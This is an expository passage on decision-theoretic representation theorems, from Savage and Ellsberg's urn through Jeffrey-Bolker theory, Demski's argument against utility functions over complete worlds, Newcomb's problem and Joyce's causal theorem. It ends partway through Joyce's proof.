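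Savage proved, without assuming that there was a coin, that the states can be divided into as many almost equally likely events as we like. "Almost equally likely" means that any r + 1 of the events together are at least as likely as any r. His proof assumed that an infinite series of events can always be combined into one, which he admitted might seem peculiar. Gaifman and Liu found a proof that does not need this assumption. Once every event has a probability, each act with finitely many outcomes amounts to a lottery, and the utilities can be derived as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them.

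### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the agent chooses first between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | £100 | nothing | nothing |
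| Bet 2 | nothing | £100 | nothing |
| Bet 3 | £100 | nothing | £100 |
| Bet 4 | nothing | £100 | £100 |

Many people choose bet 1 and then bet 4, because they know the chances of winning those bets (one third and two thirds) and can only guess at the others. This violates the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, bets 1 and 2 have the same outcome as each other, and so do bets 3 and 4. The yellow balls should therefore not affect either choice, and without them the two choices are identical.

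Savage's definition of belief absurdly implies that these people think red more likely than black, but "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both judgments. Their choices do fit a simple rule, which is to judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. Those chances are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for bets 1 to 4.

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied with an argument that uses a coin toss. Suppose package A gives you bet 1 if a fair coin lands heads and bet 4 if it lands tails, while package B gives you bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. Someone with the usual preferences prefers A's bet whichever way the coin lands. But each package has exactly an even chance of winning, however many black balls there are. If the ball is red, A wins on heads and B on tails. If it is black, A wins on tails and B on heads. If it is yellow, both win on tails.

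This is a good reason to be suspicious of the usual preferences, but it doesn't refute them. An agent who goes by the lowest possible chance is indifferent between the packages, and she can deny that preferring A's bet on heads and A's bet on tails commits her to preferring A. The drawback is that she must then reject sure-thing reasoning even for a coin she knows to be fair.

Following the principle also leads to bad decisions when the agent's choice affects which state occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smoker deciding whether to quit, with states defined by how long she will live. Since she enjoys smoking, she may prefer to smoke whatever her lifespan, and by the postulates she should then continue, even though smoking shortens lives. Savage would instead define the states by how her body reacts to smoking, which her choice does not change. To define them this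 way, an observer who is trying to find out her beliefs must already know some of them, namely which features of the world she thinks her choice does not affect.

### Acts that nobody could perform

In one of Savage's examples, a man is finishing an omelette. There are five good eggs in the bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, may be rotten. The theorem requires him to rank every function from states to outcomes, including one that yields a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu accept that he might imagine such a miracle, but they doubt that he could take it seriously enough to weigh it against real possibilities.

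Describing the outcomes more carefully makes this problem worse by adding impossible acts. Suppose you prefer lemonade on a hot day and cocoa on a cold one. These preferences violate P3 unless the outcomes mention the weather, so we need four outcomes: lemonade in the heat, lemonade in the cold, cocoa in the heat and cocoa in the cold. With two states, hot and cold, there are sixteen functions from states to outcomes, but only four are possible. Each of the other twelve pairs at least one state with an outcome that contradicts it, such as drinking lemonade in the heat when it is cold.

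Gaifman and Liu show that Savage needs fewer of these acts than he thought. Their version requires only two outcomes, of different value, that could occur in every state. We can give these the utilities 0 and 1. To find the utility of the six-egg omelette, we can use an act that yields it if the egg is good and the outcome worth 0 otherwise. If the egg has a 0.8 probability of being good, and the act is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of the outcome worth 1, then the omelette has a utility of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. This method doesn't require anyone to imagine making the omelette with a rotten egg. The result covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, but that is enough for any decision a person actually faces.

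### A prize worth more in the rain

Even this version requires each of the two basic outcomes to have the same value in every state, and preferences cannot show that it does. Suppose two people are each indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry. The first thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values money equally in both. The second thinks dry weather is twice as likely but values money twice as much when it rains, because she needs a taxi.

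If u is the first person's utility function, we can give the second 3u/4 in dry weather and 3u/2 in rain. For any act that yields x if it is dry and y if it rains,

½ × u(x) + ½ × u(y) = ⅔ × ¾u(x) + ⅓ × 3/2 u(y).

The two people therefore rank every act the same way, so if one satisfies Savage's postulates, the other does too. P3 does not distinguish between them, because it concerns only the order of outcomes, and both prefer more money to less in any weather. Under Savage's definition, both assign rain a probability of one half, which is wrong for the second person. The probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only if utility does not depend on the state.

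We could describe her outcomes as "£10 in the rain" and "£10 in the dry", as we did for the lemonade. But then Savage's theorem requires her to rank an act that gives her "£10 in the rain" on a dry day. His theory can avoid either problem, but not both.

### Starting from belief

Zynda's argument in *Representation theorems and realism about degrees of belief* applies even if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's P is the only probability function with which the expected-utility formula fits the walker's preferences, but the formula with square roots also fits them, and in that formula her degrees of belief are not probabilities.

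On both descriptions, she thinks rain more likely than no rain. This fits a view Neth finds natural, that comparative judgements of probability are psychologically real and the numbers are a device for representing them. Neth also proves a theorem that recovers numerical probabilities from preferences among simple bets, even for agents who violate expected utility elsewhere and cannot compare most of their options. That seems a reasonable answer to Zynda, but it is less helpful with the two people betting on rain, who make all the same bets even though they disagree about whether rain is as likely as dry weather.

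Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, raises a different objection. If having certain probabilities and utilities means nothing more than having the preferences that fit them, nobody can fail to maximise expected utility given their own probabilities and utilities, so telling them to do so gives them no advice. He therefore takes probabilities and utilities as given and works out which preferences an agent ought to have.

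He begins with a weak principle of dominance: prefer one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. He then adds cases in which the agent should be indifferent. In one of them, the trade-offs between two acts balance because each act is better than the other by the same amount and with the same probability. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and act A has a utility of 6 on heads and 0 on tails, while act B has a utility of 2 on both. Neither dominates the other. But the agent should be indifferent between A and a third act with a utility of 3 on both, since A is 3 better on heads and 3 worse on tails. The third act dominates B, so the agent should prefer A to B.

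When probabilities and utilities are numerical, Easwaran's principles yield every preference that expected utility theory does among acts with finite expected value. They also settle some comparisons where expected utilities are infinite or undefined, and leave others open. He counts every function from states to outcomes as an act, but the agent need not have preferences about all of them.

The argument depends mostly on the principle about trade-offs. Someone who shares Buchak's view of risk would prefer a certain 3 to an even chance of 6 or 0, and so would reject this principle. Easwaran suggests that a modified principle could accommodate such people. He also has to assume that one outcome can be better than another by a certain amount. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived those amounts from preferences among gambles, but Easwaran cannot do the same without making preference fundamental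 again.

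## Preferences over events

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks only events that could happen, such as winning £10 while it rains. The theory has no acts like the one that yields "£10 in the rain" on a dry day. *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gives each event a probability and a desirability, which measures how good it would be if the event happened.

This is enough to distinguish the two people who made all the same bets on rain and rank every act alike. Suppose that winning nothing is equally good to them in any weather. Then the woman who needs a taxi would rather win £10 in the rain than in the dry, while the other person is indifferent between these two events.

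An agent can have preferences about events that nobody chooses, such as the weather. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, suggest two ways to understand these preferences. Preferring A to B can mean that she would be more pleased to learn that A is true than that B is, or that she would make A true rather than B if she had the power.

### Averages of averages

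Two events are incompatible if they cannot both be true. For incompatible A and B, Jeffrey's rule is

des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the rule with a refreshing swim with friends, which Savage had given as an example of an outcome. Suppose the swimmer thinks there is a 0.38 chance that she will swim without getting cramp, which would be worth 10, and a 0.02 chance that she will swim and get cramp, which would be worth −10. Then

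des(swim) = (0.38 × 10 + 0.02 × (−10)) / (0.38 + 0.02) = 3.6 / 0.4 = 9.

Dividing by 0.4 converts the two probabilities into probabilities given that she swims, which are 95% and 5%.

The −10 is itself an average, because someone with cramp may or may not drown. If drowning is worth −1,000 and recovering is worth 0, and she thinks one cramp in a hundred ends in drowning, then cramp is worth −10. If she learns there is a lifeguard, cramp becomes less bad and the swim becomes better, although her tastes have not changed. Broome argues that the value of whatever we pick as an outcome will depend on beliefs in this way.

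The rule combines events using the probabilities they already have. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent can mix any two lotteries in any proportion, and Savage's agent can attach any outcome to any state. Broome gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't affect the weather, so to rank the gamble an agent must imagine a world where causes work differently. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it lets an agent keep her actual beliefs about what causes what.

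Jeffrey's theory also helps the couple who wanted to toss a coin to choose between Atlanta and Boston. To defend independence, they had to have preferences about an impossible lottery, one that yields "Boston, by a fair toss" for certain. In his theory, "we move to Boston because of a fair toss" is an event with its own probability. They can rank it above "we move to Boston because Bob wanted to" without supposing that the toss was certain to pick Boston.

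### Bolker's axioms

So far we have assumed that these numbers exist. Bolker proved in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) that they do for any agent whose ranking of events satisfies four axioms. He presented the result to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

The ordering axiom requires the agent's preferences to be complete and transitive over all events except the impossible event, which she does not rank. Completeness is very demanding when the events include everything the agent might consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent's preferences be coherently extendible. This means her preferences may have gaps, as long as there is some way to fill them that satisfies the axioms.

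The averaging axiom concerns incompatible events A and B. If the agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty, and who should therefore find "one or the other" worse than the first and better than the second. Bradley (2006) explains in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* that an event can come true only in one of the ways open to it, so it can't be better than the best of them or worse than the worst.

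Broome points out that averaging is much weaker than independence, though the two are similar. Averaging applies only to mixtures in the proportion fixed by how likely the agent thinks A and B are, while independence applies to mixtures in every proportion. Averaging does have the strong consequence that every event in the ranking must have a positive probability. If B had a probability of zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, so it would not lie strictly between A and B. The agent therefore has to leave out of the ranking anything she is certain will not happen.

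Impartiality is the least obvious of the axioms. It allows us to use a third event to test whether two equally desirable events are also equally probable. Suppose a student will be given one room in a college. She finds the east wing and the west wing equally good, at 0, and would love a room in the tower, at 6, which has a probability of 0.1. If the east wing has a probability of 0.2 and the west wing 0.5, then

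des(east or tower) = 0.6 / 0.3 = 2

des(west or tower) = 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

She would rather hear "east or tower", because the east wing is less likely than the other, which makes the tower more probable given that news. She would be indifferent only if the two wings were equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for any third event that is incompatible with the other two and differs from them in desirability.

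A ranking can satisfy averaging and still fail this test. In one example, an agent will draw one of twelve equally likely tickets. Eight tickets are worth 0 (event A), two are worth 1 and −1 (event B), one is worth 3 (event C) and one is worth 6 (event D). She values an event at the number x for which the cubed differences between its tickets' values and x add up to zero. She therefore values A and B at 0. She values "A or C" and "B or C" equally, at 1, so the test with C implies that A and B are equally probable. But she values "A or D" at 2 and "B or D" at about 2.46, so the test with D implies that A is more probable. Her ranking satisfies averaging because cubing preserves the sign of a difference, but no assignment of probabilities and desirabilities fits it.

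Broome finds impartiality unsatisfactory in one respect, because the only reason to expect its test to work is that desirability is a probability-weighted average, which the axioms were supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's P4, which says that the choice of prize doesn't affect which event an agent would rather bet on, has the same fault.

The continuity axiom applies to infinite sequences of events. For example, "the letter arrives within a day", "the letter arrives within two days", and so on each include the event before, and together they make up "the letter arrives eventually". If the agent prefers that last event to a swim, then from some number of days onwards she must also prefer "the letter arrives within that many days" to a swim. The same holds if she prefers the swim, and for sequences in which the events narrow instead of growing. As a result, in Bolker's theorem, the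 probability that one of several incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, even when there are infinitely many of them.

### Events that can always be divided

Bolker also assumes that the events form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. In a Boolean algebra, if A and B are events, so are "not A" and "A or B". Complete means that joining any collection of events with "or", however large, gives another event. Atomless means that every possible event has a narrower possible event inside it, so there is always a further distinction to draw. For example, the event that the agent swims contains the event that she swims and gets cramp, which contains the event that she swims, gets cramp and drowns.

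A spinner illustrates an atomless algebra. The events are sets of points where the pointer might stop, and two sets count as the same event if they differ only by a set of zero length. Every event with positive length contains a shorter one that also has positive length. A single point has zero length, so "the pointer stops exactly there" is not an event that the agent ranks. For the same reason, an atomless algebra contains no event so specific that only one possible world fits it.

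Like Savage's P6, this assumption provides an unlimited supply of small events for measuring the others. It is no more realistic than P6 as a description of how anyone thinks, but an agent can work with coarse events and divide them when she needs to. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models the refinement of values in this way, adding to Jeffrey and Bolker's framework an operation by which an agent refines her representation of a decision.

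### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that an agent ranks the events of a complete atomless algebra, and that her ranking satisfies the four axioms. Bolker's theorem states that there are then a probability function P and a second function V such that she ranks A at least as high as B exactly when

V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

V is a signed measure: it adds up over incompatible events, as probability does, but can be negative. The desirability of A is V(A)/P(A), so V(A) is the probability of A times its desirability. For the swim, V was 3.8 without cramp and −0.2 with it, for a total of 3.6. Since V and P both add up, the desirability of "A or B" for incompatible A and B is [V(A) + V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)], which is Jeffrey's rule.

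Bolker later described the proof's main ideas without the technicalities in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. The idea is to measure how far each event falls short of a given level in the ranking. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, call the proof rather complicated and know of no introduction to it for students. Bolker first studied rankings of this kind hoping to prove theorems about the mathematics of quantum mechanics, but he never managed to.

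1. Suppose for a moment that P and V exist. The shortfall of A from level x is J_x(A) = xP(A) − V(A), which equals P(A) times the difference between x and the desirability of A. It is negative if A is above the level, positive if A is below it and zero if A is on it. The swim's shortfall from level 9 is 9 × 0.4 − 3.6 = 0. Shortfalls add up, so the shortfall of "A or B" is J_x(A) + J_x(B).

2. Now start from the ranking alone. Bolker proves that any ranking that satisfies averaging, together with his continuity assumptions, has shortfall functions of this kind. There is one for each level, it adds up over incompatible events, and for each event it rises with the level and is zero at exactly one. Averaging makes this plausible. If two incompatible events are both above a level, then "one or the other" is above it too, just as the sum of two negative numbers is negative.

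3. Nothing yet connects the shortfalls at different levels. Suppose A and B are both on level x, and adding C moves both of them to level y. Then J_y(A) + J_y(C) and J_y(B) + J_y(C) are both zero, so J_y(A) = J_y(B). Impartiality says that if A and B pass this test at one new level, they pass it at every other. So when J_x and J_y do not distinguish A from B, none of the other shortfall functions does either. Bolker proves that impartiality holds exactly when every shortfall function is a combination of the same two, such as 3J_x − 2J_y. The eccentric agent's shortfalls involve cubes, and it takes four functions to generate them all.

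4. Choose a combination that is positive for every event, scale it so that the certain event gets 1, and call it P. Choose a second combination as V, with its sign such that V/P increases as we go up the ranking. Each J_x is then a multiple of P minus a multiple of V. It is zero for the events on level x, so V/P takes the same value for all of them, and that value is their desirability.

### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

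In step 4, more than one combination may be positive for every event. Any of them can serve as the probability function, with a matching change to the desirabilities. That is why Bolker's theorem determines probabilities less precisely than Savage's.

Suppose one of three things will happen on the walk: the walker will get a lift from a friend, she will get soaked, or the walk will be uneventful. Assume that every way of getting a lift is equally good to her, and likewise for the other two. On one account of her attitudes, their probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and their desirabilities are 1, −1 and 0. On another, the probabilities are 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2 and the desirabilities are 2/3, −2 and 0. The table gives the desirability of each event we can make from the three.

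| Event | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 | 2/3 |
| Lift or uneventful | 1/3 | 2/7 |
| Uneventful | 0 | 0 |
| Lift or soaking | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Soaking or uneventful | −1/3 | −2/5 |
| Soaking | −1 | −2 |

Both columns put the seven events in the same order, so we cannot tell from her ranking whether she thinks a lift and a soaking are equally likely, or thinks a lift is three times as likely but would hate a soaking three times as much as she would enjoy a lift. Dividing the events more finely would not help, because both accounts would still imply the same ranking.

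The second account comes from the first by a simple recipe. If we set the scale so that the certain event has a desirability of 0, then for suitable numbers a and c,

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × des(A)) and des′(A) = a × des(A) / (1 + c × des(A)).

The example uses a = 1 and c = 1/2. Bolker's uniqueness theorem shows that every alternative account has this form, apart from a constant shift of the scale. Here a must be positive, and c must leave every event with a positive probability. For the walker, c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the probability of a lift can be anything between 0 and 1/2. Only events exactly as desirable as the certain event, such as an uneventful walk, have the same probability on every account. The impartiality test is for comparing the probabilities of equally desirable events, so it does not apply to a lift and a soaking. Samet and Schmeidler report that the logician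 Kurt Gödel suggested the structure of these alternatives to Jeffrey.

Savage's agent would settle the matter by saying whether she would rather win a prize if she gets a lift or if she gets soaked. Jeffrey's theory includes such bets only if the agent thinks somebody might actually offer them. According to Bolker and Jeffrey, Savage's theory can determine more because it uses more preferences, including preferences about impossible acts.

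### What would fix the probabilities

If the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower bound, the recipe yields no alternative probabilities. If c were positive, some event would be bad enough to get a negative probability, and if c were negative, some event would be good enough to. So c must be 0, and the probabilities are unique.

Most theories prohibit unbounded utilities because of the St Petersburg paradox. If a game pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, its expected utility is infinite. To construct the game, someone has to attach these probabilities to the prizes. In Jeffrey's theory, events keep the probabilities the agent already gives them, so utilities can be unbounded as long as ever better events become unlikely quickly enough.

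But we would have trouble telling whether an agent's preferences were unbounded. It isn't enough for desirabilities to be unbounded in one direction, since a change of scale can produce that. If the desirabilities of events approach 1 but never reach it, taking a = 1 and c = −1 makes them grow without limit while leaving the ranking the same. An agent whose preferences are unbounded in both directions has no best or worst event, but the same is true of some other agents. Broome could not find an intuitive description of what else must be true of an agent with unbounded preferences, and he calls Jeffrey's condition opaque.

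It seems more promising to ask the agent which of two events she thinks more likely. Steele and Stefánsson cite a 1964 result by Villegas, which implies that two probability functions on an atomless algebra are identical if they order all events alike. So any two rival accounts of an agent's attitudes disagree about some comparison of this kind. For the walker, we can use the impartiality test to divide "uneventful" into two equally probable halves, each with probability 1/4 on every account. If she thinks a lift exactly as likely as one of the halves, then a lift also has probability 1/4, which leaves only the first account. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* proves a related theorem for finitely many comparisons. Under its conditions, an agent's preferences and her judgements of comparative confidence together determine a unique probability function, although her judgements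 of confidence alone may not.

This solution gives up Savage's aim of deriving belief entirely from preference. Bradley's paper offers one that does not. He adds conditional events to the ranking, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled", and proves that the probabilities are then unique and the desirabilities unique up to a positive linear transformation. The desirability of "C if it rains, D if it doesn't" is

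P(rain) × des(rain and C) + P(no rain) × des(no rain and D).

This is Savage's formula, except that the value of C may depend on the weather. Jeffrey's rule holds in the same theory for events joined by "or", so Bradley concludes that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are compatible. But Bradley's agent has to rank "fine tomorrow if this coin lands heads, wet if it lands tails", which is very close to the gambles Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

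### Outcomes recovered from preferences

Samet and Schmeidler bring outcomes back into the theory in a different way. Their example is Eve, a researcher who has just submitted a paper to a journal. The journal will accept it, reject it or request a revision, and she cares only about which of these happens. In Savage's theory a state does not include an outcome, because the outcome also depends on the act. But Eve has already acted, so each state now determines what happens to her paper, and "the paper is accepted" is an event. She also ranks other events. For instance, she may hope that Alice will be the editor instead of Bob, if she thinks Alice is more likely to accept the paper.

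Samet and Schmeidler impose seven axioms on Eve's ranking. Five are close to conditions of Savage's or Bolker's. She is not indifferent among all events, her preferences are complete and transitive, the states can be divided into events too small to reverse a strict preference, and her ranking satisfies versions of averaging and impartiality. The other two axioms are about outcomes:

- Once an outcome is settled, further information makes no difference. Eve finds "accepted, with Alice as editor" exactly as good as "accepted".
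- Only the relative likelihoods of outcomes matter. If her preferences indicate that any two outcomes are in the same proportion within E as within F, she is indifferent between E and F.

They prove that a ranking satisfies all seven axioms if and only if there are a probability function P on events and a utility function u on outcomes such that Eve ranks each event E by

Σ u(c) × P(c given E),

where the sum runs over the outcomes c. Unlike Bolker, they do not assume continuity, and the agent may have events of probability zero, which they identify from her preferences.

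An observer who knows Eve's ranking can also work out what her outcomes are. He looks for the largest events whose parts are all equally desirable to her. "Alice is the editor" doesn't qualify, because Eve would prefer some of the ways it could be true over others. "The paper needs a revision" does qualify, and no larger event that contains it does. Two outcomes that Eve likes equally would count as one, but that makes no difference to the representation. Savage's observer has to guess the outcomes first.

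Samet and Schmeidler's theorem shows that an event in Jeffrey's theory can serve as an outcome even if it can be divided forever. If every part of "the paper is accepted" is equally good, the probabilities of the parts do not affect its value. Broome had argued that no event could serve as an outcome, because in an atomless algebra every event can be divided and its value is an average over the parts. His argument still raises a doubt about whether people have preferences like these. Acceptance might lead to a job or to an embarrassing retraction, and if Eve cares about those things, "accepted" is not an outcome, just as the swim was not.

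Restoring outcomes does not make the probabilities unique. Suppose Eve thinks rejection, revision and acceptance are equally likely and gives them utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, produce the same ranking of events. For example, "accepted or rejected" is exactly as good as "needs a revision" on both accounts, with an expected utility of 1/2 on the first and 3/4 on the second. On the second account, Eve is more optimistic but gains less when a revision turns into an acceptance. Samet and Schmeidler prove that alternative accounts always differ in this way, with more optimistic beliefs offset by smaller gains at the top of the scale. Probabilities within an outcome are unique, so Eve's ranking does determine how likely she thinks it is that Alice was the editor, given that the paper was accepted.

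### Values without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski argues against the common view that an agent's utility function first assigns a number to each complete possible world, and that the value of an event is then an average of those numbers. He calls his target reductive utility. It holds that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that the agent's preferences come from a utility function on worlds, and that a computer could calculate that function.

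Demski objects that an agent starts with things it can think about, not with a view of the whole universe, and that for this purpose tables and chairs are as basic as quarks. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent can assign probabilities and desirabilities directly to events about tables and chairs. These must satisfy Jeffrey's rule, but the agent need not derive them from the values of complete worlds, and an atomless algebra has no complete worlds to evaluate. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

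In his main example, which concerns computability, an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates the utility of a world can read the digits until it finds a 1, and then print 10. But if the agent never presses the button, the program never stops reading. No other program does better, because any program that stops has read only finitely many digits, and a 1 might come later. So this utility function is not computable, even though the preference is easy to understand.

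An agent that evaluates events has no such difficulty. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will press the button on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. The desirability of its situation is then 0. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), so the desirability is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10, or about −3.3 after one day and −7.8 after three. The agent can calculate these values and that pressing the button now has a desirability of 10, so it presses the button at once.

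The example does not show that the agent lacks a utility function on worlds. Bolker points out that when the events are sets of worlds, as they are in the example, P and V determine such a function, just as the mass and volume of every part of an object determine its density at each point. Demski accepts that there may be an underlying function but denies that the agent has to be able to compute it.

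A reviewer, in a review published with the essay, replies that the gain from this approach is unproven. The reviewer agrees that specifying what an agent's preferences are about is a real problem, especially if the agent's understanding of physics may change. But the reviewer argues that Jeffrey and Bolker offer at best a hint of a solution, because they do not say what language the agent uses to formulate its propositions or how it should revise their desirabilities as it learns. The reviewer also thinks that another approach can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, and doubts that we need uncomputable ones.

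The reviewer's strongest point is a variation on the button example. Suppose the agent picks a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each digit, runs it, and presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. A computer could easily simulate this. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, called Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The desirability of the agent's situation depends on this number, so evaluating events is no more computable here than evaluating worlds. Demski's calculation worked because he had chosen convenient probabilities.

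Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as they are not too easy to exploit. He concedes that if delay had a real benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually. The reviewer was not persuaded that this version solves the problem.

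In a later comment, Demski said he had conflated three claims: that beliefs can apply directly to events, that values can too, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange once values apply to events. The example of the random program is evidence only against the hope that such functions will be easy to handle. Bolker's theorem supports the claim about values, since it derives desirabilities from a ranking of events without referring to the value of a world.

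## Choosing which event to make true

Bolker's theorem doesn't distinguish the events that are things the agent can do from other events, so we have to add a menu to get from her ranking to a choice. In Jeffrey's theory, a menu is a set of incompatible events of the form "I do this", and the agent chooses by making one of them true. Demski describes a decision in these terms in *coherent care*, where the agent has beliefs and values and there is a set of events she can make true.

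An agent can make few events true just by choosing them. The walker can make "I take the umbrella" true, but "I stay dry" also depends on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* restricts options to what an agent can adopt immediately and at will. By that standard, "I take the umbrella every day this week" is not an option on Monday morning, because the walker will have to decide again on Tuesday.

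### What menus leave out

Someone may prefer rain tomorrow to the signing of a treaty on another continent, or the reverse, without being able to bring about either. Bolker's theorem assumes that she has such preferences as well as preferences between her own options, so her choices reveal only a small part of the ranking. Suppose she can take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the day may be wet or dry. This gives four possibilities, and joining one or more of them with "or" gives 15 events. Those events form 105 pairs, and her choice in the morning is evidence about her preference in only one of them.

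Offering her more menus would reveal only some of her preferences between events. If an experimenter gave her a machine for making rain, she would be choosing whether to make "I cause rain" true, which is a different event from "it rains". A gardener might welcome rain but be unwilling to impose it on her neighbours. The axioms also cover events that nobody can choose as such, like "rain or snow", which the averaging axiom places between rain and snow. Someone who ranked it above both would violate that axiom, but her choices of umbrellas, meals and holidays might still fit expected utility perfectly. So consistent choices don't show that an agent satisfies Bolker's axioms.

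Samet and Schmeidler's two readings of preference can also rank an agent's own acts differently. An act can be both news to her and something she brings about, and the best act to learn of may not be the best one to perform.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

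| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that she values only the money, in proportion to its amount, and that whichever option she takes, there is a 99% probability that the predictor foresaw it. Then

des(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

des(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

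"I take one box" is much better news. Evidential decision theory, the rule that Jeffrey first proposed, recommends making true the event on the menu with the highest desirability, so it recommends taking one box. With these prizes, it does so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theorists reply that the box is already full or already empty, and that nothing the player does now will change it. If x is her probability that it is full, then

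EU(one box) = 1,000,000x

EU(two boxes) = 1,001,000x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000,000x + 1,000.

Taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever x is. The evidential calculation uses a different probability of a full box for each option, because each option is evidence about the prediction, while the causal calculation uses the same probability for both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed the causal theory in the 1970s, described the evidential quantity as an act's value as news and the causal quantity as its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals.

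Savage's formula gives the causal answer only if we choose the right states. If we define them as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, his formula gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, as Jeffrey's does. For a causal theorist, these states have the same fault as the smoker's lifespan, since the player's choice affects which of them occurs. David Lewis avoided this fault by requiring each state to specify how everything the agent cares about depends on what she does. Jeffrey's formula needs no such restriction, since it gives the same result however we divide up the possibilities.

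Defenders of taking one box point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. They can agree that it would have been worth becoming a one-boxer before the prediction, and still hold that someone who now faces the boxes should take both. Some philosophers think that a perfectly accurate predictor makes a difference, since the player must then leave with either $1,000,000 or $1,000. But the causal argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because a player who leaves with the million would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

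Some less fanciful medical examples have the same structure. A condition causes both an illness and a liking for some harmless activity, so the activity is a sign of the illness but doesn't contribute to it. Ellery Eells argued that evidential theory gives the same answer as causal theory in such cases. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her choice would provide, so she learns nothing more about the condition or the prediction by choosing. This defence works only for people who know themselves well, so the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the player about how she decides.

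In Newcomb's problem, the player can rank "I take one box" far above "I take two boxes" as events, satisfy every axiom, and still take both boxes. Her choice therefore doesn't show that her preferences are incoherent, and the problem is not a counterexample to Bolker's theorem. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, another chapter of Schwarz's course notes, describes it as a drawback of the causal theory that rational agents sometimes choose an act less desirable than one they could have chosen. Anyone who infers the player's ranking of events from her choice has to know which decision rule she follows.

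### A theorem for both rules

Bolker's theorem supported evidential theory, but for a long time there was no equally good theorem for causal theory. Gibbard adapted Savage's theorem by requiring the agent to be certain that her acts do not affect the states, but his version kept the impossible acts. Brad Armendt adapted a theorem of Peter Fishburn's that requires acts that can compensate for anything. One such act would have to make an agent indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace.

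The philosopher James Joyce built on Bolker's work instead. His 1999 theorem, set out in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts from two rankings. One compares how likely events are under different suppositions, such as "the box is full, supposing I take one box" and "the box is full, supposing I take two". The other compares how good events are under different suppositions. The suppositions must include every available act.

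The proof has two main stages:

1. Hold one supposition fixed. Joyce requires the agent's judgements under it to satisfy the laws of comparative probability and a version of Bolker's axioms, and to fit together. She then has a probability function and a desirability function for that supposition. Her judgements of likelihood make the probabilities unique.

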